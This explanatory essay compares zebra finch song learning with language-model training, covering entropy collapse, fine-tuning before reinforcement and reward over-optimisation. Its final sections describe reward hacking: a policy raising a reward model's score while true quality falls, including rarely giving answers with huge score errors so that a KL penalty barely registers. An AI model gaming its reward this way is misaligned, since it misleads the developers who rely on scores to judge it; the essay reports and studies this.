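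There is always another pitch between any two pitches, but nobody knows whether every hard proof has a comparable series of easier problems leading up to it. Zebra finches also had the advantage that their deliberate variation hardly shrank during training, so they kept producing renditions beyond their new average. In Chen Yang's experiment, by contrast, a model's average number of different answers per problem fell from 18 to about 4 during reinforcement.

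## What happens if variation disappears too early?

A zebra finch's song loses most of its variation by about day 90, and a language model's answers often lose much of theirs during reinforcement learning. Some of this loss is a sign of success, because a learner that has found a good version has less reason to try others. But a learner that loses its variation before finding a good version may be stuck with a poor one.

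### Where a young finch's variation comes from

Much of the variation in a young bird's song comes from LMAN, the forebrain nucleus at the end of the basal ganglia loop. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, researchers silenced LMAN in seven young zebra finches with a drug that stops neurons from firing. When the birds sang again, typically within 30 to 90 minutes, their songs were far more regular. In six birds aged 59 to 72 days, the average score for syllable variability fell from 0.46 to 0.26, lower than the score for adults singing to themselves. The order of the syllables also became about as regular as an adult's. The effect was temporary, and one 59-day-old bird's variation returned the next day.

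So by about two months of age, the direct motor pathway can already produce a regular song, but LMAN's input prevents it from doing so. LMAN neurons fired in a different pattern each time a bird sang. The correlation between renditions averaged 0.05, compared with 0.90 for neurons in the motor pathway of adults. Still, the firing of 13 of 17 LMAN neurons was weakly tied to the timing of the song, which fits the idea that LMAN also biases the song towards better versions.

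### Losing LMAN early or late

Bottjer and colleagues (1984) and Scharff and Nottebohm (1991) had already shown that permanent damage to this circuit affects young and adult finches differently. A juvenile that loses LMAN develops an impoverished song that becomes repetitive too early, while an adult with the same damage sings much as before, at least in the short term.

Destroying LMAN removes variation, but it also removes LMAN's bias towards better versions and, within a few days, causes the synapses in RA to mature. Any of these changes could stop a song from changing, so we can't conclude that the young birds fail because they can no longer explore. In the drug experiment, variation disappeared within about an hour, too soon for slow rewiring to be the cause. But the experiment was too brief to show how a bird's song would develop if he lost only his variation.

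### Settling one piece at a time

A healthy finch reduces the variation in different parts of his song at different times. In *Vocal Exploration Is Locally Regulated during Song Learning*, Ravbar, Lipkind and colleagues (2012) trained young zebra finches on recordings of a single repeated syllable and, once a bird had mastered it, switched to recordings that alternated it with a new one. In the ten birds that learned the longer song, the new syllable varied widely and then settled, while the variation in the old one stayed about the same. A bird could therefore switch between exploring and repeating several times within one song.

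Ravbar and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale in eight birds. Parts of a syllable only milliseconds apart settled at different times, and each part became less variable as it approached its target. The researchers suggest that either LMAN's circuit adjusts the variation from moment to moment, or RA becomes less sensitive to it at some points in the song.

*Inhibition protects acquired song segments during vocal learning in zebra finches* (Vallentin et al., 2016) describes a related mechanism in HVC. A tutor's song makes HVC neurons fire in a juvenile, but in an adult, inhibitory neurons suppress this response. The more of the song a bird had learned, the stronger the inhibition was, regardless of his age. It suppressed the response to parts he had mastered but not to parts he was still refining. This may stop further listening from overwriting finished parts of the song.

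Inhibition also changes in RA. According to *Vocal learning promotes patterned inhibitory connectivity* (2017), the inhibitory connections there are random at first, and song learning prunes many of them. Those that remain mostly link pairs of neurons that connect to each other. So a song crystallizes through changes in several brain areas, not only in LMAN.

### Learning faster, copying worse

Besides switching off the synapses where a young finch's learning first appears, Schreiner and colleagues briefly increased the activity of neurons in the basal ganglia. The birds learned faster for a short time, and their songs remained different afterwards.

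Birds with the boost learned faster, but Duke University School of Medicine reports that they could end up with worse copies of their tutors' songs. The researchers measured learning by whether a rendition sounded more like the bird's earlier or later singing, so a bird could count as a fast learner even if his final song was a poor copy.

If the circuit stores whatever the bird sings during the hours of consolidation, a change that happens too quickly could become permanent before he has time to correct it. That would explain the poor copies, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

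### A simulated bird with two pathways

Sankar, Suryawanshi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual pathway architecture in songbirds enables robust sensorimotor learning*, explored this problem in a computer simulation. Their simulated bird practises 1,000 times a day for 60 days, from day 40 to day 100. It learns as follows:

1. A fast pathway through the basal ganglia varies the song. When a rendition turns out better than the recent average, the connections behind it change to make that version more likely.
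2. A slow pathway runs directly from HVC to RA. It starts with no strength and gradually copies whatever RA is already doing.
3. Each night, the simulation randomly disturbs the connections of the fast pathway. The disturbance is larger after a day in which they changed little.
4. The slow pathway eventually dominates the song, so variation from the fast pathway has less effect.

The rules for changing the connections are

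$$\Delta W_{\text{fast}} = \eta_{\text{fast}}\, h\, b\,(R-\bar R), \qquad \Delta W_{\text{slow}} = \eta_{\text{slow}}\, h\, m$$

Here $h$, $b$ and $m$ are the activity of neurons in HVC, the basal ganglia and RA, $R-\bar R$ is the performance prediction error, and each $\eta$ is a learning rate. Only the fast rule includes the reward, so the slow pathway stores good and bad singing alike and relies on the fast pathway to find a good version first.

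The simulated vocal organ has many settings that are better than any similar setting but still far from the best. A learner that accepts only small improvements will stop at the first of these *local peaks* it reaches. The overnight disturbance can push the learner off that peak. With the disturbance, 93 per cent of simulated attempts ended close to the best solution, compared with 60 per cent without it.

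Suppose a bird is stuck on a low peak, has a 10 per cent chance each night of getting within reach of the highest one, and stays there once he does. His chance of getting there within 20 nights is 88 per cent. If the slow pathway fixes his song after five nights, his chance is only 41 per cent.

The simulation had this problem when the slow pathway learned too quickly. Its learning rate could vary about twentyfold without causing the problem, but at five times the top of that range, the slow pathway stored poor versions before the fast pathway had found better ones.

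Sankar and colleagues also removed each pathway at different ages. Success in the table means a final score above 0.7, where 1 is the best possible.

| Simulated age | Fast pathway removed | Slow pathway removed |
|---|---|---|
| Day 40 | Poor copy, with little later improvement | No stable song |
| Day 70 | Success falls from 91% to 80%, and learning stops | Success falls to 0% |
| Day 100 | Typical score stays at 0.98 | Success falls to 0% |

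The left-hand column resembles the results of real lesions. The simulation could also explain how song can settle while LMAN stays active. Variation in the fast pathway was the same at day 100 as at day 40, but variation in the song fell by about 90 per cent because the slow pathway had grown stronger.

It is still only a simulation, and some of its agreement with real birds comes from how the researchers built it. Real juveniles often sing worse after a night's sleep, and those whose singing worsens more tend to end up with better copies of the tutor's song. But the simulated cause, random change in the synapses between HVC and the basal ganglia, is an assumption, and one of the *eLife* reviewers noted that none of the cited papers really supports it. The same reviewer objected that connections in the model can switch between exciting and inhibiting their targets. Another asked whether steady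 extra noise would work as well as a disturbance at night. The researchers had not tested this in the two-pathway model.

The reported figures also leave some doubt about how much the second pathway helps. A single-pathway learner whose noise faded with age succeeded up to about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the two-pathway model without overnight disturbance. Simulated annealing, a standard method that starts with large random moves and gradually reduces them, also did well. The successful learners all made large jumps early on and smaller ones later.

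### Falling entropy in language models

A language model has no equivalent of LMAN, so reinforcement directly changes the probabilities it samples from. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. During training, researchers usually report the average entropy of the model's next-token choices.

Verma describes a feedback loop in which rewarding successful answers makes them more likely, so the model explores less, finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set of answers. This happens only if the rewarded answers were already common. A model that chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent has an entropy of 0.50 (using natural logarithms). Entropy falls to 0.33 if rewards move the split to 90 and 10, but rises to 0.61 if they favour the rarer token and move the split to 70 and 30. Entropy usually falls because models mostly succeed by doing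 what they already tend to do. A reward that favours one kind of answer can also reduce variety directly.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73 per cent of their entropy and made 76 per cent of their eventual improvement. The relation between performance $R$ and entropy $H$ fitted a simple curve:

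$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to the results. If the curve continues to hold, performance cannot rise above $b - a$, the value it reaches when entropy is zero. The two percentages are consistent with the formula. If entropy falls from about 0.3 to zero, the first 73 per cent of the fall produces 76 per cent of the total improvement, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

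Cui and colleagues traced most of the fall to a small share of tokens and designed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that restrain updates on those tokens. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training software package, the methods improved on a standard algorithm by an average of 2.0 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 per cent for one with 32 billion.

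### Which variety is worth keeping?

The fitted curve does not hold across training methods. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six reinforcement algorithms, which ranked differently by entropy than by score. One algorithm drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training, yet its models solved 61 and 71 per cent of a standard set of mathematics problems. Among the smaller models, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the highest average accuracy across five tests. Yu, Li and Wu trained each model only once with each algorithm, so some of the differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

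Yu and colleagues explain the mismatch by dividing up the entropy of a model's complete answers. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, then

$$H = H(\text{right or wrong}) + p\,H(\text{correct answers}) + (1-p)\,H(\text{wrong answers})$$

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using either of two methods equally often, and otherwise gives one of eight equally likely wrong answers. The table compares three models that training might produce:

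| Model | Accuracy | Correct methods | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2 | 2.08 |
| A | 95% | 2 | 0.96 |
| B | 95% | 1 | 0.30 |
| C | 50% | 1 | 1.73 |

Model C keeps the most entropy but is the worst of the three, because nearly all its variety is in its mistakes. Model A loses more than half the original entropy but keeps all of the useful variety.

Real models' mistakes were also more varied than their correct answers. Average token entropy was higher in wrong answers in all 12 cases that Yu and colleagues displayed. But as well as removing mistakes, training reduced the variety of correct methods to some extent in every model for which they could report it.

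In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 per cent accuracy to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps and did not recover. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so almost every attempt failed, leaving very few correct answers for training to reinforce.

*SCOPE-RL* (2025) also found that more entropy is not always better. It held entropy at different levels, and performance was best at an intermediate one. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy had collapsed further were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

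### Can a model copy too much before reinforcement?

A model can also lose variety before reinforcement learning starts. Supervised fine-tuning often goes through the same demonstrations several times, and each pass makes the model more likely to reproduce them.

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that the model that scores best after fine-tuning will also score best after reinforcement. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics. A Mistral model fine-tuned for eight passes through its demonstrations scored higher than one fine-tuned for two, but it was clearly worse after reinforcement. More passes also raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score after fine-tuning but lowered its final score. Training on short, easy demonstrations produced quick early gains but weaker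 final results than training on examples of mixed length.

Pass@64 was a better predictor of how the fine-tuned models ranked after reinforcement. The figures below show how closely each measure's ranking matched that final ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What varied during fine-tuning | Model | Accuracy on one attempt | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama, 8 billion | 0.75 | 0.95 |
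| Number of examples and passes | Mistral, 12 billion | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama, 8 billion | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral, 12 billion | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 counts variety only when it includes correct answers, so it avoids the problem with Model C. However, some repetition helped in most of Kang and colleagues' experiments. Two passes through half the demonstrations gave better results than one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement.

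Two studies that changed the method of copying found similar effects. A technique in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) leaves the model with higher entropy than standard fine-tuning. During reinforcement, models trained this way improved slowly at first and then overtook the others. *PriFT* (2026) compared several fine-tuning methods, including DFT, which changes the weight of each training token as the model learns. DFT produced a better model than standard fine-tuning, but that model gained less from reinforcement, especially when the test allowed 16 attempts per problem.

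*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found no such harm. Its models learned facts about invented people and then had to combine remembered facts with others given in the prompt. Between 3,000 and 4,000 steps of fine-tuning, a model almost memorised its training data and its entropy fell by nearly half, yet it did just as well after reinforcement learning. Stopping the fine-tuning much earlier led to clearly worse results.

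The same study gave two models the same reinforcement learning, starting from almost identical entropy, a measure of how varied their output was. One had copied examples of the two separate skills, and the other had copied examples that already combined them. The first was then better at unfamiliar combinations, so what a model had copied mattered more than the variety of its output. Memorisation may also have done less harm than usual in this task, since half of the task was remembering facts.

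Advice in reviews of the field fits both sets of results. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several passes help when fine-tuning is the final stage, but that an earlier version of the model can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning usually gives the highest reported performance. Developers therefore have good reason to fine-tune first and some reason to stop before the fine-tuned model's score peaks.

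### Order, timing or amount?

The order of copying and reinforcement explains little by itself. Copying first usually works well for language models, but it can also narrow the later search. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which reinforcement after fine-tuning mostly sharpened what a model could already do, while reinforcement applied directly to partly pretrained models could also raise the share of problems they could solve given many attempts. The finch's brain does not follow a strict order, since it stores finished parts of the song while he is still working on others.

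In the two-pathway simulation, too little noise left the learner stuck at a poor local optimum, and too much kept it from settling. *SCOPE-RL* found a similar pattern with entropy.

The most plausible lesson common to finches and language models is that the timing of the loss matters. Removing LMAN ruins a young finch's song but has little immediate effect on a finished one, and heavy fine-tuning does most harm when the model still has a lot to learn from reinforcement. But age and the number of training steps are poor guides to when variation should fall. Finches stabilise each part of the song as it approaches its target. The closest equivalent in a language model would be to let it become predictable on problems it has mastered while it keeps exploring the rest. Chen and colleagues did something similar by concentrating reinforcement on problems a model had just failed, and its coverage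 on the harder tests improved.

The analogy is limited because a finch can stop varying one syllable without affecting the next, but training a language model on one problem may also make its answers to other problems less varied.

### Getting variety back

Developers can intervene when a model's entropy falls too far. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes Entrocraft, a method that discards some of the sampled answers so that entropy follows a curve developers choose. Models trained this way kept improving on additional data where others levelled off. Developers can also replace the frozen reference during training, as in ProRL, or return to a copy saved before the collapse.

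Raising entropy does not necessarily restore what a model has lost. The simplest way to raise it is to sample at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. This makes mistakes more likely as well as forgotten methods, so it could turn Model B into something closer to Model C. Returning to an earlier saved copy is safer because that copy still contains the original methods.

A finch can't be restored to an earlier state, and his ability to learn a new song narrows as he grows up. Practice, and not only age, seems to help close this learning period. In *Vocal practice regulates singing activity–dependent genes underlying age-independent vocal learning in songbirds* (2018), researchers prevented young zebra finches from singing from about day 30 until an average of day 102 by fitting them with a small weight that changed their posture. The birds could hear their fathers throughout,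 and they were still able to learn by practising as adults.

Researchers have also restored some of this flexibility in adults. In *Disinhibition enables vocal repertoire expansion after a critical period* (2024), they used light to silence inhibitory neurons in the HVC of six adult zebra finches while playing them an unfamiliar song 200 times a day for four weeks. The birds began to sing new syllables. This fits Vallentin and colleagues' finding that inhibition protects what a bird has already learned.

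Even a crystallized song seems to need active maintenance. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026), researchers suppressed dopamine in Area X for a tenth of a second at a time while adult finches sang. When they did this near the point where one repetition leads into the next, the song began to lose its fixed form.

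## Do songbirds also learn from the preferences of others?

White noise is a rough analogue of the human judgements in RLHF. An experimenter chooses an arbitrary rule for when to play it, and a finch may well hear it as his own mistake. Female songbirds are a closer match because they prefer some songs to others and show it. In a few species, researchers have studied whether females' reactions change what a young male ends up singing.

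### The cowbird's wing stroke

Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other species' nests, so a young male grows up without a cowbird father to copy. In experiments published in 1983, Meredith West and Andrew King raised males from North Carolina with females from Texas. The males grew up singing "with a distinct Texas twang", according to *Learning to Sing*, a popular account. Female cowbirds don't sing, so the males could not have copied the twang from them.

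West and King then filmed males and females living together, and found the answer only when they slowed the tape down, West recalled in *Revisiting West and King 1988* (Sridhar, 2020). After certain songs, a female would flick one wing away from her body. They called this a wing stroke and reported it in *Nature* in 1988. When they played recordings to females, the songs that had drawn wing strokes were also very good at making a female adopt her mating posture. A young male can therefore learn from wing strokes which of his songs are likely to work in the breeding season.

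Most songs get no response, and West, King and Goldstein (2003) suggest in *Singing, socializing, and the music effect* that this is why a female's wing stroke makes such an impression on a male. He may jump off his perch, hop towards her and repeat the song that prompted it, and he seems to retain such songs for later.

In *A role of her own*, Smith, King and West housed half of a group of young South Dakota males with females from their own population and half with females from Indiana. They cite earlier work in which females influenced which parts of a song a male kept or dropped and prompted him to improvise. West and colleagues report that in experiments comparing local with distant females, local females gave more wing strokes. Males living with local females reached mature song sooner and sang songs that females responded to more strongly.

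The researchers chose which females a male lived with but did not control when those females moved their wings. Females also responded more to males who turned towards them while singing, so an attentive male might learn faster and receive more wing strokes. West and colleagues also raise the possibility that the wing stroke rewards a male for repeating himself, whatever he is singing.

Female reactions alone were not enough to produce a normal song. West told Sridhar that males raised only with females sang abnormally, and that males raised only with other males sang somewhat better but still not normally. West's main reservation about the 1988 work was that the birds lived in soundproof chambers with companions they had not chosen. This affected at least one result, because females' preferences looked innate in the chambers, but in flocks the females changed them in response to the birds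 around them.

### Songs that a young male drops

Several other songbirds practise more songs than they keep. Young male swamp sparrows, the classic example, try out several times as many song types as they sing as adults. An audience may also influence which songs these birds keep, but a bird could drop a song for other reasons, such as a poor match to what he remembers.

In one population of Savannah sparrows, females are unlikely to influence which song a young male finally keeps. According to *Mechanisms of Cultural Evolution in the Songs of Wild Bird Populations*, most first-year males there have crystallized their songs before the females return in spring. Females might still influence which songs a male learns in the first place, because he can watch how they respond to adult males during his first summer. Rival males, which arrive before the females, may also influence which song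 he keeps.

### A female on a screen

Young zebra finches do have a tutor, so an audience could help or hinder their copying. In *Female Social Feedback Reveals Non-imitative Mechanisms of Vocal Learning in Zebra Finches*, Carouso-Peck and Goldstein (2019) tested this with videos of a female doing a "fluff-up", in which she fluffs out her feathers. This signals arousal and is too quick for people to notice at normal speed.

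According to *Imperceptible movements guide juvenile zebra finch song development* (2019), the experiment used nine pairs of brothers, who stayed with their parents for their first 35 days and then moved to separate soundproof containers. In each pair, one brother saw a video when he sang, while the other saw the same video at times that did not depend on his own singing. The brothers who got a response to their singing later copied the tutor's song significantly more accurately.

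Since most finches have a template by day 35, the videos probably helped with practice rather than with memorising the song. Comparing brothers also rules out some inherited differences between families as an explanation. But nine pairs is a small sample. In a test that counts only which brother copied better, it would have to be the one who got responses in at least eight of the nine pairs to meet the usual standard of significance.

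The two conditions were not perfectly separate. According to the notes in *Supplementary Data 1 for "Female social feedback reveals non-imitative mechanisms"* (Carouso-Peck, 2018), a video also played if five minutes passed without song. Some videos also followed the control birds' songs by chance. Both would tend to make the difference between the brothers smaller, so neither is a reason to doubt that it exists.

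The experiment does not establish Carouso-Peck's claim in the 2019 announcement that the female "guides the baby's song toward her favorite version". Wilke points out in *Image of the Day* that the feedback did not depend on how good the song was. Because the video followed good and bad attempts alike, a bird could not learn from it which to repeat.

The same is true in RLHF, where only differences in reward change the odds between answers. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. The finches' own templates presumably set the direction of their improvement, and the video made them better at using those templates.

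How it did so is unclear. Wilke suggests that the response encouraged the birds to keep practising, but both groups sang at similar rates, so the amount of practice doesn't explain the difference. A bird who gets a response might pay more attention to what he has just sung. Video alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *Adding colour-realistic video images to audio playbacks increases stimulus engagement*, young finches took more interest in a tutor's song when a video accompanied it but copied it no better.

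The same laboratory then looked for fluff-ups in ordinary families. Carouso-Peck, Menyhart and colleagues (2020), in *Contingent parental responses are naturally associated with zebra finch song learning*, found that the more often a mother fluffed up in response to her son's singing, the better he learned. Sons also copied more accurately if their fathers often sang just after them, and less accurately if their fathers sang just before. But the researchers observed these families without intervening, so mothers may respond more to sons who already sing well.

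### A live female in the cage

Bistere, Gomez-Guzman and colleagues (2024), in *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches*, raised 18 young males with a live adult female and 15 alone, and played them all the same artificial song through a loudspeaker. As adults, the males raised with a female sang songs with a median similarity of 46 per cent to the artificial song, compared with 28 per cent for those raised alone.

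Seven birds that had never heard the song scored 32 per cent on average, so the birds raised alone had apparently copied almost nothing from it. The researchers knew the fathers of 16 of the birds and could check whether they had copied them instead:

| How the bird grew up | Average similarity to the loudspeaker's song | Average similarity to his father's song |
|---|---|---|
| With a female (10 birds) | 46% | 37% |
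| Alone (6 birds) | 20% | 48% |

The birds raised alone sang more like the fathers they had left at about a month old. Birds housed with a female learned more of the new song, though the difference between the two scores in the first row was not statistically significant. The female's company seems to have affected both which song a bird copied and how well he copied it. Unlike the brothers in the video experiment, many of these birds were young enough to be memorising a song while she was there. Bistere and colleagues acknowledge that her reactions to the loudspeaker could also have helped.

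The final songs may slightly exaggerate the benefit. Male zebra finches sing a little more precisely to a female than when alone, according to an account of work with adolescent males (UCSF, 2011). The birds in this study seem to have still had their companions when researchers recorded their adult songs. But a small gain in precision is unlikely to explain a gap of 18 percentage points.

Female zebra finches make short calls. To see whether these calls guide practice, the researchers fitted females with microphones and followed six more juveniles. They excluded one that never developed a regular song. For three of the other five, the female called more during the juvenile's singing as he got older. These three copied best, with similarities of 42 to 73 per cent, compared with 19 and 29 per cent for the other two.

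The calls may have taught the birds, or females may call more at a better song. One female's behaviour favours the second explanation. She lived first with one of the good learners and later with one of the poor ones, and her calling increased only with the good learner. The researchers also found no significant improvement in a syllable just after a call. They suggest playing recorded calls to young birds, either in response to their singing or at unrelated times. This test would more closely match the video experiment.

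This study is the closest thing to an independent follow-up of Carouso-Peck and Goldstein's result, but it is not a replication because it compared company with solitude. The earlier experiment showed both brothers the same videos and changed only the timing.

### The song a young bird wants to hear

A young finch's own preferences may matter before any audience responds to him. Researchers gave 12 juvenile males two keys to peck. One was more likely to play the father's song, and the other the song of a neighbour from the same room. Each bird heard both songs 30 times a day whichever key he preferred, so a favourite song had no advantage from being played more often.

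On average, the birds preferred their father's song between days 40 and 50 and the neighbour's between days 60 and 65. The ten birds whose adult songs the researchers recorded had all copied their fathers. Among them, the peak strength of the early preference for the father's song accounted for about 73 per cent of the variation in how closely they copied it.

The birds had lived with their fathers until about day 37, though, and may already have memorised the song when the test began. A strong preference could then result from a good memory of the song rather than cause it. Either way, the preference is the learner's own and concerns which example he copies. The closest equivalent in a language model would be the choice of training text, which developers make for the model.

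### What dopamine follows during courtship

An adult male zebra finch also sings to females, and his dopamine signals change when he does. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (2023), which Gadagkar summarises, Roeser and colleagues recorded dopamine in thirsty adult males that could drink, sing alone or court a female. They measured it in Area X and in another part of the basal ganglia not connected to the song circuit.

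When a male was alone, cues that water was available affected dopamine in both places, while errors in his song affected it only in Area X, as in the earlier experiments on solitary practice. Both responses shrank when he courted a female. Her calls produced large, reliable dopamine releases, mainly in Area X, when they overlapped with his song, but had small, unreliable effects at other times.

Anderson and Whitney (2025), in *Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior*, note that the overall level of dopamine in Area X is higher when a male sings to a female. This might have hidden the usual response to a well-sung syllable by leaving little room for a further rise. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the calls produced large rises in the same situation.

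Gadagkar suggests that the system that evaluates song during practice may do so less during a performance and respond to the audience instead. A burst of dopamine in Area X can change an adult's song when experimenters trigger it with light, but we don't yet know whether a female's calls can also change his song. To find out, researchers would have to check whether a male later sings more of the versions that had drawn calls.

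If a female's calls do change a young male's song, the effect probably starts in the basal ganglia rather than in HVC. Bistere and colleagues compared their HVC recordings from juveniles with earlier ones from adults. A female's call changed the number of times a neuron fired in 6 of 22 cases while juveniles were singing, but in none of 98 cases while adults were. The juvenile recordings came from only nine neurons in four birds, and the neurons' average firing did not change.

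### Choosing between songs or copying one better

The female cowbird's wing stroke is the closest of these cases to RLHF. The male sings several songs, the female responds to some of them with a wing stroke, and he keeps the ones she liked. As in RLHF, her preferences act on what he already produces. According to *Learning to Sing*, a male cowbird has four to seven variations on a basic song, so a female has only a few to choose from unless he improvises.

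A female cowbird judges the learner's songs directly, whereas RLHF uses a reward model trained on people's judgments. She also occasionally signals approval of a single song, rather than comparing several as people do in RLHF.

The zebra finch videos had a different effect, because they helped a bird reach a target he had already memorised. The equivalent in a language model would be feedback that made it better at imitating its demonstrations. Standard RLHF is instead supposed to favour answers that people like, even when those answers differ from the demonstrations.

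None of these studies tested what happens when an audience prefers a different song from the one a bird has already memorised. The experiment with Texas females came closest, because the females drew males away from the song of the males' own population. But those males lived with birds that don't sing, so no live tutor competed with the females' influence. In Bistere and colleagues' experiment, both competing songs were examples to copy, and the researchers didn't control what the female preferred.

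A variation on the video experiment could test this directly. A young finch would memorise his father's song, then see a fluff-up only when he sang a particular syllable at a higher pitch than his father does. His brother would see the same videos at times unrelated to pitch. If the first bird sang the syllable higher than his brother as an adult, the audience's reaction would have moved his song away from the one he memorised. The videos might well have no effect, since a strobe light did not detectably change finches' pitch in Murdoch and colleagues' experiment, even though the birds avoided it.

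## When does reinforcement distort what a language model learned by imitation?

Training can move a language model away from good behaviour it copied from people when the reward model wrongly predicts what people would prefer. Developers use the KL penalty to limit this damage, but it is less effective than its simple formula suggests.

### A rising score and falling quality

In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without paying for huge numbers of human ratings. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Finally, they optimised answers against a small reward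 model and scored them with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two curves fitted the results, one for reinforcement learning and one for best-of-n sampling, which means writing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(A - B\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(A - B \ln d)$$

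The constants $A$ and $B$ differ between the two methods. With best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = A/2B$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, quality returns to its starting level at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The same divergence can therefore be safe with one method and harmful with the other. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

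Larger reward models made the decline less steep. The larger language model gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more, although the researchers tried only two sizes of language model.

They suggest two main causes. First, picking the highest-scoring answers partly selects ones that the reward model overrates by luck. If those errors are ordinary random noise, they slow the improvement but cannot reverse it. Second, training can reach answers unlike any the reward model learned from, and this can reverse the improvement. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

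In these experiments, a KL penalty stopped the language model sooner but did not raise the gold score it reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to ending training early, and warn that the result may depend on their settings.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve that fitted reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

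### How much more data helps

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, so a language model should be able to move further before quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much further. In their theory, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

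$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is also a candidate answer to a new prompt. The proof limits the gain in two ways. First, a policy within a divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the data cannot help a policy do better than picking the best of those answers, and the best one improves only slowly as their number grows.

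If $p$ is 1, the data limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so five hundred times as much data raises the limit by 37 per cent. Doubling the limit would mean raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true quality each could achieve on new prompts. The square root of $\ln M$ explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the variation across all their settings. But for the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. The results therefore support slow growth more strongly than this exact formula.

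These experiments chose or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had already written. They did not train the model, and no human judged the results. Still, developers can use the theory's rule that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Another defence is to collect new comparisons during training, so that the reward model learns about the answers the language model now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of $k$ such rounds by assuming that the constants stay the same and the distances add up:

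$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(A - B\ln d + B \ln k)$$

Under this formula, four rounds would make the peak four times as far away and four times as high. They did not test it and expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

### Rare, enormous errors

The KL penalty is meant to keep a model's outputs in the range where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

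A policy can behave like the reference model almost all the time and still raise its average score by occasionally giving an answer whose score is far too high. If the error is 1,000, giving such answers one time in 100 raises the average by 10. If the error is a million, giving them one time in 100,000 has the same effect. The table shows the KL divergence of each policy when the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed) and when it is $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

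| Size of error | How often the policy seeks it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero while the score stays at least 10 points higher. True quality hardly changes, because almost every answer is the same as before. Making beta larger does not help, since a policy can always go further into the tail. The usual formula for the best policy does not apply, because the sum $Z$ it divides by to make the probabilities add up to 1 is infinite.

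The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty weight would more likely lead to both high scores and high divergence, perhaps with real improvement. They consider the failure more likely when developers cap the divergence, since the most efficient way to raise the score within the cap is to make the rare errors larger. A real model writes answers of limited length, so its possible scores are finite and can only approximate a heavy tail.

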